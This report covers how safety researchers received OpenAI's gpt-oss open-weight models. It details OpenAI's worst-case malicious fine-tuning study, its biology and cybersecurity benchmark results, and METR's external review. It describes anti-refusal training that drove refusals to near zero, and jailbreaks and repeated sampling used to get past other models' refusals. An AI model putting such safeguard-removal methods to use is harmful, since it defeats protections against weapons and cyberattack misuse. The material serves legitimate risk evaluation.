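# How the AI safety community received OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight models

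## OpenAI's return to open weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it and modify it. Alongside the models, OpenAI published a safety study in which its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reported in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that even these versions stayed below the capability level it classes as High, and that this result informed its decision to release the models.

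Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), collected many of the first reactions from people worried about the risks of advanced AI. Most of those who commented on the testing liked it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company "did a lot right". David Manheim, who said he was no fan of open-sourcing frontier models, thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, but called that "a very low bar". They agreed less about what the tests had established. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests but gave about a 25% chance that the larger model would count as High in hindsight.

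Greenblatt thought that the release made the world safer on net, but Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI had made "a huge mistake". His main concern was that Chinese companies could now catch up faster through distillation, that is, by training their own models on the outputs of gpt-oss.

### What open weights are

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what text it produces. Most leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them. Publishing the weights does not by itself make a model open source in the strict sense, which Singh (2025), in *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*, said also requires releasing the training data, the complete source code and the methods. OpenAI did not release its training data, and Goldman (2025),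 in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported the chip analyst Dylan Patel's view that the company had built gpt-oss only from publicly known architectural components to avoid giving away trade secrets.

Two properties of an open-weight release matter for safety. The first is that nobody can undo it. If a hosted model turns out to help with something dangerous, its owner can retrain it, add a filter, ban the user or switch it off. None of these measures affects a copy that someone else has already downloaded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post that Gizmodo quoted that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." His colleague Aidan Clark wrote that "This one can't be deprecated" (that is, retired), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

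Users can also train the safeguards away. A chat model refuses to explain how to make a weapon because its developer trained it to refuse, and further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo this. Fine-tuning can also add skills. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the release, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or optimize them directly for harm, and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access afterwards. Testers therefore need to assess what a capable person could turn the model into, not just how the published version behaves, and a mistake in that assessment cannot be undone after release.

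These properties also make open models useful. A hospital or government office can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to a vendor, and a researcher can inspect and modify it. OpenAI's early partners, including the telecoms company Orange, were already trying such uses.

### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI's first well-known decision about weights was to withhold them. On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending on 5 November with the full model, whose release The Next Web covered in *Remember that scary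 AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

The discussion of GPT-2 already included fine-tuning for misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned the model on four extremist ideologies and shown that it could generate propaganda for each. OpenAI reported this alongside the final release and said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

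The company then stopped releasing language models openly, though it still released other kinds, such as the speech recognizer Whisper. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld even the model's size, citing competition and safety. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, quoted Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, as saying of the earlier policy of openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Sutskever expected that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. He also conceded that safety was not yet as salient a reason for secrecy as competition. This makes the later reversal less surprising, since competition can also push a company to release its models openly.

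In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons step by step before it answers. Its performance at a reportedly low cost shook the industry. On 31 January, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) also reports him saying that some people at OpenAI disagreed and that the matter was not the company's highest priority. That spring, industry insiders gave Fortune (2025) commercial reasons as well. They said that business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that OpenAI's shrinking lead made it harder to justify keeping everything closed.

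Altman announced the plan on 31 March. He promised to test the model under OpenAI's usual safety policy and to do extra work because people would modify it after release, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it without a new date to allow more safety tests and a review of what he called high-risk areas. On 23 July the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* promised a supportive environment for open-weight models and said America needed leading ones, but left each release decision to the developer. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August. Altman presented it as part of "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values".

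### What OpenAI released

The numbers in the names are approximate parameter counts. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and the smaller 20.9 billion, but each uses only a fraction of them to process a token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer of the larger model contains 128 subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks four of them for each token, so about 5.1 billion parameters are active at a time (3.6 billion in the smaller model). OpenAI also compressed most of the weights to just over four bits each, so the larger model fits on a single data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller runs in 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Both models handle only text. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, commercially or not.

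OpenAI claimed that the larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, one of the reasoning models it was then selling, on the main reasoning tests, and that the smaller one performed about as well as the older o3-mini. The larger model scored 92.5% without tools on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Goldman noted that OpenAI declined to compare the models' general performance with that of DeepSeek's models or Qwen, the open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI did make that comparison in its biology safety tests.

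People complained almost immediately that the models knew too little about the world, and OpenAI's own figures gave these complaints some support. The company had tested the models on short factual questions without web access.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (general facts), correct | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
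| PersonQA (facts about people), correct | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |

A hallucination here is a wrong answer given instead of declining to answer. OpenAI considered the results normal for small models, which have less room to store facts, and pointed out that web search reduces the problem. Some users speculated that the company had deliberately removed general knowledge or had trained the models mostly on machine-written text. Mowshowitz quoted a user who estimated that the smaller model had about a tenth of the broad knowledge of comparable models from Google and Mistral, but the SimpleQA scores the user cited, 6.7 against 10 to 12, differ by less than a factor of two.

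Other early testers were impressed, though, and some of the disappointment came from faulty set-ups. Håvard Ihle, who runs the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, got a score of 35.5% from gpt-oss through one hosting route and 40.2% through another.

Weak general knowledge does not show that gpt-oss poses little risk, although one commenter concluded that it posed "next to zero risk because it just isn't very capable". OpenAI found that biology was the model's strongest area among those it tested for danger, and an attacker could fill gaps in its knowledge with a search tool and specialist training data.

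### The Preparedness Framework and the meaning of High

OpenAI judged the release by its own policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The version in force, dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has High capability if it significantly increases existing routes to such harm. A further threshold, Critical, applies to models that open up an unprecedented route.

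In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the person could have got from the tools available in 2021, so other strong models in 2025 do not make the threshold harder to meet. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice automatically.

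OpenAI bases the classification on more than a single score. It runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, and then the Safety Advisory Group, a body of its own senior staff, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. For a model whose weights will become public, the policy calls for testers to fine-tune it first. OpenAI did this and called it malicious fine-tuning. Under the policy, the results of any single effort to bring out a model's abilities are a lower bound on what people may later get from it, which is a serious caveat for weights that stay in circulation for years.

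The High label matters because OpenAI may deploy a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. Its examples of safeguards are refusals that withstand manipulation, monitoring that catches malicious users, and limiting access to people it trusts. All of these depend on OpenAI running the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the refusals, nobody can monitor private use, and everyone has access. A High rating would have come close to ruling out the release, unless OpenAI had invoked a separate clause that lets it relax its requirements after a rival has released a comparably dangerous system.

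Safety researchers had complained about the definition of "High" capability before gpt-oss existed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the April version, objected that the biology threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, and called the cybersecurity threshold vague too. Two people can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a model is High. OpenAI had already written that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology.

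In the model card, OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models as a group, even if it stayed below High. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. This is a claim about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. The model could have passed this test even if it had reached High.

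In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework it had applied to gpt-oss as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to launch, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### Whose opinions these are

In this report, "the AI safety community" loosely means people who work on severe risks from AI or regularly write about them: researchers at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, former laboratory staff such as Adler, independent commentators such as Mowshowitz, and the outside experts whom OpenAI asked to review its study. Those reviewers were METR, which measures dangerous capabilities in AI models, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI's own safety staff also have ties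 to this community, but they ran the tests, so their approval of them is weak evidence of how the community reacted.

The surviving record is mostly posts by individuals on X, forums and newsletters, plus a few reviewers' reports. The reviewers saw unpublished details, but OpenAI had chosen the reviewers. Many of the posts date from the first few days, before anyone had used the models for long, and Mowshowitz picked which ones to quote. People with no strong view had little reason to write. Independent praise from several well-informed people for the same feature of the study is some evidence about the study, but poor evidence about what most safety researchers thought of the release. Counting posts for and against would not make that evidence better.

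## How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger of a release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cited the technical reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. They objected that this method tests the model as published, while a determined attacker would retrain it before using it. In their own tests, gpt-oss as released scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats, because it refused to answer. After an extra round of training that rewarded it for complying, it scored 62.5%.

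The five authors, all at OpenAI, therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves, as an attacker might, producing one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They compared both with other models and, in biology, with human experts. They wanted to know how capable gpt-oss was compared with what already existed, and how much more capable someone could make it after release. They did not try to assess the overall level of risk, which OpenAI judges through its wider Preparedness process.

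Wallace and colleagues worked with a version of the larger model from shortly before the end of its training, so their figures differ slightly from those in the model card. They also left out AI self-improvement, the Preparedness Framework's third area. High capability in that area means the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The team thought gpt-oss was far from that level and that some extra fine-tuning was unlikely to get it there.

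### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good knowledge of machine learning, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data on harmful subjects, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on an existing one.

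That takes far more skill than the novice in the framework's definition of High capability in biology would have. The definition could still apply, since a skilled group could retrain the model and pass it on to people with little skill.

Money alone does not clearly separate the assumed attacker from a developer. OpenAI reported that the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, that comes to about $4 million, a seven-figure sum like the attacker's budget. But this figure leaves out failed experiments, staff, data and years of earlier research, which presumably account for most of the gap between attacker and developer.

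The simulated attacker was in one respect stronger than most real ones would be. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own software and methods for training reasoning models, and they ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting throughout. But some plausible actors have more resources than the study assumed. METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, gave an example that the threat model does not cover, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

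The paper describes the training only in general terms, and OpenAI did not release the retrained models. Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of describing the training at this level of detail outweighed the help it might give attackers.

### Anti-refusal training and domain-specific training

Most of the retraining used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI had already used it extensively to teach gpt-oss to reason, so Wallace and colleagues did not expect more of it to change the model's general abilities much. They hoped for improvements in particular areas.

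Anti-refusal training, which rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests, brought its refusal rate on them close to 0%. After the training settings were slightly adjusted, the model also kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This would have surprised nobody in the field, because researchers had removed the safeguards from open models several times before, and users had already published "uncensored" versions of some of them.

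Domain-specific training aims to make the model better in a particular field. An attacker could do this deliberately, but Wallace and colleagues pointed out that the same improvement could also be a side effect of fine-tuning the model for ordinary science or legitimate security work.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while reasoning, because its earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biology risk tests. It combined this with public and internal sets of biology questions, the anti-refusal data, and the data it had used to train its own web-research system. Early experiments showed that the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. To train that skill, OpenAI used o3, its strongest reasoning model when the tests were designed, to insert errors into existing procedures for gpt-oss to find. Assembling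 some of these materials took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, which OpenAI saw as one more reason to treat the result as an upper estimate.

### What the biology tests measured

There is no acceptable way to test directly whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so Wallace and colleagues used four internal benchmarks that stand in for parts of the work. Most contain harmless questions about laboratory practice, and only one led to many refusals.

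*Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting* is a multiple-choice test that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens. The questions cover things that people in a field know but rarely write down. Answering one might require knowing the right researchers or having tried a procedure. The answer that most experts chose was right 80% of the time, but OpenAI reported that only the best fifth of individual experts scored above 63%.

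The released model scored zero on *Gryphon Free Response*, a long-answer test whose questions cover the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Another language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. The expert baseline is about 20%.

*ProtocolQA* tests whether a model can fix a published laboratory procedure to which a serious error has been added. The model is given the altered procedure and a description of what went wrong. OpenAI converted 108 of the original multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions, which are harder, and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates. The baseline is 54%, which Wallace and colleagues describe as the 80th percentile of the experts. The model card instead lists it as their consensus score and adds a median of 42%.

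For *TroubleshootingBench*, a new benchmark, scientists wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that could not be found online, then invented realistic mistakes and described the failed results. Using such procedures guards against a weakness of ProtocolQA, whose procedures may have been in a model's training data. The final set has 52 procedures. Twelve experts answered one question on each, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%.

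For comparison, Wallace and colleagues ran three of the strongest open-weight models then available, all Chinese: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers used jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) and repeated sampling when these models would not answer, but did not retrain them. They also ran a version of o3 without refusals, as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could already get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts.

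### How far the biology scores rose

The table gives the percentages that Wallace and colleagues charted. Each of the rows for gpt-oss adds something to the row above it.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| with anti-refusal training | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| and with web browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
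| and with extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Most of the improvement came from anti-refusal training and browsing. Anti-refusal training accounts for most of the rise on Gryphon Free Response, where the model evidently already had the knowledge. Browsing added more than eight points on Tacit Knowledge. The extra biology training, which took the most specialist effort, added 0.3 points on Tacit Knowledge, 4.6 on Gryphon Free Response, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench. Some of the tests have margins of error several points wide, so the smaller of these gains may be noise.

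Wallace and colleagues made training data specifically for diagnosing failed experiments, but the full retraining raised the model's scores on the two tests of this skill by only 1.7 points on ProtocolQA and 2.7 on TroubleshootingBench. The model still finished well below the experts on both. A model of this size may not be able to learn the skill easily, or the researchers may have had too little good data. They acknowledged that their training sets were fairly small.

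The high scores on Gryphon Free Response also need careful interpretation. The fully retrained model scored more than three times the expert baseline, but so did all three Chinese models without any retraining. The rubric gives points for covering a list of facts, which may also favour a model that writes at length over an expert with limited time.

Wallace and colleagues also tried using more computing power on each answer, by having many copies of the model answer the same question independently and taking the most common answer. This did not improve the results further.

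The comparison with o3 depends heavily on the practical tests. With browsing, the refusal-free version of o3 scored 39.2% on ProtocolQA and 32.2% on TroubleshootingBench, 11 and 6.5 points more than the retrained gpt-oss. It led by half a point on Gryphon Free Response. On Tacit Knowledge, the two were about a point apart. The retrained gpt-oss scored higher according to the text of OpenAI's paper, but o3 scored higher according to the model card for the release version.

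For the model card, OpenAI also tested the models on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, another of the outside reviewers. Every model beat the average human score of 40%, and o3 scored highest. OpenAI added that because gpt-oss cannot process images, it would be of limited use in laboratory work that depends on visual information.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio also worked with Wallace and colleagues on four of its own automated tests, which are a useful check because OpenAI did not design them.

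The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with pathogens that experts selected. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on common laboratory methods. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in virology experiments. Human experts average 22% on its original questions. Because those include images, Wallace and colleagues used only the 101 questions that make sense as text alone. World-Class Biology has 70 open questions that require expertise very few specialists have.

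Averaged over the four tests, the retrained versions of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI used Perplexity's Deep Research product as a stand-in for R1 with browsing, because Perplexity had implied that the product ran on R1. This makes the size of the gap less certain, since nobody outside Perplexity knew exactly what else the product contained.

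The retrained gpt-oss also did about as well as o3 on these tests. The claim that it was less capable than o3 is weakest here, because the internal tests showed a clear difference and the outside tests did not. SecureBio's wider assessment supports the claim more strongly. According to OpenAI, it included biological design problems, tasks for AI agents and manual attempts to draw out dangerous answers, and SecureBio found gpt-oss below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". SecureBio placed gpt-oss generally above R1-0528.

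Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the study was under way, too late for SecureBio to include. OpenAI did its own comparison of them with gpt-oss and found that they had reached a competitive level. So the finding that gpt-oss did not outperform other open models depends partly on two models that only OpenAI tested.

Later results on the same tests suggest that the scores are at least roughly reproducible. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a Meta model, gpt-oss as released scored 47.4% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, give or take 6.2 points. That was higher than Code World Model, which did about as well as human experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 47.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much newer open model, although the two reports may not have run the test in the same way. It also cautions that the test measures how well a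 model answers questions, not how well it plans or carries out an experiment. SecureBio itself still used three of the four tests on a later OpenAI model, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges. These are hacking-competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or decodes a message to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The 264 training challenges were at high-school or college level or of unclassified difficulty. The model worked in a simulated computer with common security tools and could browse the web, except for sites where people had posted solutions. The team reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test.

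They also used five cyber ranges, small emulated networks in which the model has to explore, find weaknesses and chain several steps together to reach a goal. OpenAI rated four as easy and one as medium. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores, but expected a security professional to complete all five ranges and most of the capture-the-flag challenges. They thought a poor result would be strong evidence that a model lacked skills needed to carry out attacks on its own, but that a good result would not show it had reached High.

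The training achieved very little. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's, by three percentage points according to the model card. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints. According to the paper, some models had some success with hints, but according to the model card, none completed a scenario with or without them.

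Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods. They trained gpt-oss to imitate another OpenAI model's successful solutions, and they had it propose several next steps at each point and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four points or brought gpt-oss level with o3.

That left repetition. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so they estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They fitted their results to the formula

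pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where pass@k is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts, and p is the chance of success in a single attempt. The exponent α allows for the fact that repeated attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, every attempt is a fresh chance. If it is smaller, the model tends to fail in the same way again, and extra attempts help less. To take invented numbers, with p at 20% the model would need seven attempts to reach 75% if α were 1, but 39 if α were 0.5.

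The fitted curve gave a rough estimate of 367 attempts, using a method that Wallace and colleagues called naive. The model card describes 16 attempts per challenge, and if the curve rests on about that many, the estimate is more than twenty times the number of attempts in the data. The target is also somewhat unclear, because the caption of the relevant chart refers to a professional level of 50%.

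Whether needing 367 attempts would stop an attacker depends on the attack. Someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system can't risk hundreds of failures. But Wallace and colleagues noted that someone searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on their own computer could make that many attempts if they had the money.

### Why one area improved and the other did not

According to Wallace and colleagues, the results differed because most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and neither helped much in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss never refused the security tasks. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

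The model failed because it ran commands that took too long, made mistakes in using its tools, ignored hints, abandoned promising approaches and sometimes just guessed. These are weaknesses in carrying out any long task and have little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks, so training on a few hundred hacking puzzles was unlikely to fix them.

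If this explanation is right, the cybersecurity result reflects the state of general-purpose models in mid-2025 more than any lasting limit, and better models should do much better without special training in hacking. Results over the following months fit that prediction. OpenAI said that its GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). TechInformed reported that a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 76% a few months afterwards. Both models are closed, so their scores do not show what an attacker could have done with gpt-oss, but they do show how quickly the wider field moved past the level the study had measured.

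### The two conclusions

Wallace and colleagues drew one conclusion from the comparison with closed models and another from the comparison with open ones.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss "underperforms OpenAI o3", a model that OpenAI had classed as below High in both biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model did score lower on average in the internal tests, but it nearly tied with o3 on two of the four biology tests, and the two models were about level on SecureBio's automated tests. Whether the comparison shows that the retrained model was also below High depends on how far below the threshold o3 was, and METR described o3 as close to it. By the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

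OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models, but that it "does not substantially advance the frontier". It made no such claim about cybersecurity, because it compared gpt-oss only with o3 in that area.

The table supports the wording about biology fairly well. DeepSeek and Qwen were ahead of gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response, and Kimi was almost level with it on Tacit Knowledge. The clear exception is TroubleshootingBench, the test designed to be hardest to pass from published material alone. There gpt-oss beat all three competitors by a statistically significant margin, even before any retraining, although it still fell well short of the experts.

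The retrained gpt-oss had an advantage over the Chinese models because it had a browser and special training, and they had neither. When another model matched it anyway, that advantage strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little, but it also means that the retrained version's lead on other tests may overstate the real difference. The fairest comparison uses the released gpt-oss without a browser, and on most tests at least one of the other models came close to that version or beat it.

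### The limitations the authors stated

Wallace and colleagues gave several reasons why a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they had:

- Their training data was small and left gaps. It had plenty of puzzles about cryptography, for example, but no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.
- They gave the model simple tools. Other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several agents or by helping the model keep track of its progress, and specialist software or a combination of models might also help.
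- Much dangerous ability depends on knowing facts, and reinforcement learning mostly improves reasoning. An attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data.

They were equally cautious about the comparison with other models. The ranking changed from test to test, most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real task, and random variation made close results hard to separate. Test scores also leave out things that matter to someone choosing a model, such as how easy it is to run and fine-tune, and how often it hallucinates. Hallucination probably counts against gpt-oss, which does it at a high rate on factual questions.

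Because of the limits on training and tools, the study probably underestimated what a well-equipped attacker could do with gpt-oss. But those limits apply even more strongly to the Chinese models, which the study did not retrain at all. An underestimate of gpt-oss therefore weakens the claim that it stayed below a fixed danger threshold more than it weakens the claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available.

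Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on the second claim alone. If every developer compares its model only with the latest open one, a series of small steps could take open models to High or beyond without any single release appearing to matter. They expected that even small open models might reach High at the current pace, and that releasing models safely would then require new methods, such as ways to stop people fine-tuning a model for particular tasks.

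### The conference version

The paper appeared again in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. In the new abstract, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) described the method and both comparisons exactly as before but changed the conclusion. In August 2025 they had written that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version, they wrote that the results led them to believe "that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

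The earlier sentence reported part of the company's reasons, which outsiders could hardly dispute. The later one is a claim about the effects of the release, and it is broader than the tests alone can establish, because they measured what the model could do on benchmarks, not how much harm anyone did with it. "Net new" also emphasizes marginal risk, which the authors had already written in the August paper that they weighted more heavily than in earlier OpenAI releases, because a developer can do little about a model once its weights are public.

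OpenAI also relied on the study when it later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to sort content according to a written policy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, the company decided that the worst-case estimate for gpt-oss applied to these models too because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data.

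## The outside review and the praise for OpenAI's process

Most of the praise from safety researchers was for OpenAI's testing and how much of it the company disclosed. Someone who praised the study could have meant that OpenAI was right to retrain gpt-oss and test the result at all, that it tested well, or that it made the right decision about the release, without necessarily believing all three. Mowshowitz, for example, approved of the testing but thought the release was a mistake.

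OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that external experts had reviewed its methodology, which it said "marks a step forward in setting new safety standards for open-weight models". Judging that claim requires knowing what the experts examined and whether other developers later followed OpenAI's example.

### What METR reviewed

METR published its own account of the review. Its task was to help OpenAI determine whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss past the company's danger thresholds in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI required each recommendation to concern catastrophic risk and to either improve how it elicited dangerous capabilities or propose additional evaluations. OpenAI also had to be able to carry out the recommendation within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole and took no position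 on whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

The deadline of less than three weeks ruled out some of the most informative tests. A company can rerun a benchmark or add a training set in that time, but it can hardly recruit novices and compare how they perform in a laboratory with and without a model's help. OpenAI could have adopted every recommendation and still not known how well its benchmarks predict real harm.

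Before METR gave any advice, OpenAI sent the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of its training data and tasks, and transcripts from its tests. The draft's results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had already put through malicious fine-tuning. The reviewers also had an hour to question the researchers, according to OpenAI's model card. After receiving their recommendations, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

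This order let the reviewers influence the experiments while OpenAI could still change them, but METR had to give its advice before seeing how gpt-oss behaved. Afterwards, METR read the published paper to check which changes OpenAI had made. It did not retrain the model or reproduce any of the scores.

In biology, SecureBio filled some of this gap by running its own tests on the retrained model. The model card describes no comparable outside testing in cybersecurity.

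Three months later, OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it had asked outsiders to check its methods rather than repeat the work because worst-case retraining takes infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major laboratories have. For GPT-5, released in the same month as gpt-oss, it had given outside evaluators early versions to test for themselves. Some also received versions with fewer safeguards or could read the model's reasoning.

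The explanation is plausible. If professional evaluators cannot do this kind of retraining, most attackers probably can't either, which supports OpenAI's view that it had simulated an unusually capable attacker. But the same shortage of equipment and skill meant nobody outside the company could say whether a better training run would have drawn more capability from the model. METR could judge whether the plan was sensible, but it had to rely on OpenAI for the rest.

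### The 17 recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. It later counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Type of recommendation | High-urgency, implemented | All, implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

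OpenAI took most of the advice on how to bring out the model's abilities, but only a third of the advice on further tests. METR described only the six urgent recommendations individually, so outsiders cannot judge how much the four evaluations OpenAI rejected would have added, though METR evidently considered them less pressing.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test on faulty laboratory procedures. METR had noticed that o3, which it described as close to the High threshold, beat the expert baseline on the other three biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA was therefore the test most likely to decide a model's classification. METR asked OpenAI to check the test for faults and to train gpt-oss on similar material. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated what models could do, so it corrected the test and reran all the models.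 It also added the training set of procedures with deliberately inserted errors.

According to the model card, the reviewers also prompted a new test of protocol debugging, using material that no model could have seen in training. That description fits TroubleshootingBench, the test on which gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the Chinese open models. If the review led to TroubleshootingBench, outside advice produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. That would be better evidence that the review was useful than the number of recommendations OpenAI adopted.

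The remaining urgent requests on elicitation were about reporting:

- METR wanted plots showing how the biology and cybersecurity scores changed when the model had more computing power or more attempts. It counted this as implemented although it found such plots for only one evaluation. OpenAI's own list says it added them for both areas.
- It asked what computing power, expertise and data OpenAI assumed an attacker with few resources would have. The paper's section on the threat model was OpenAI's answer.
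- It asked for refusal rates before and after the retraining, so that readers could tell a model that would not answer from one that could not. OpenAI responded with separate results for the version that had only gone through anti-refusal training.

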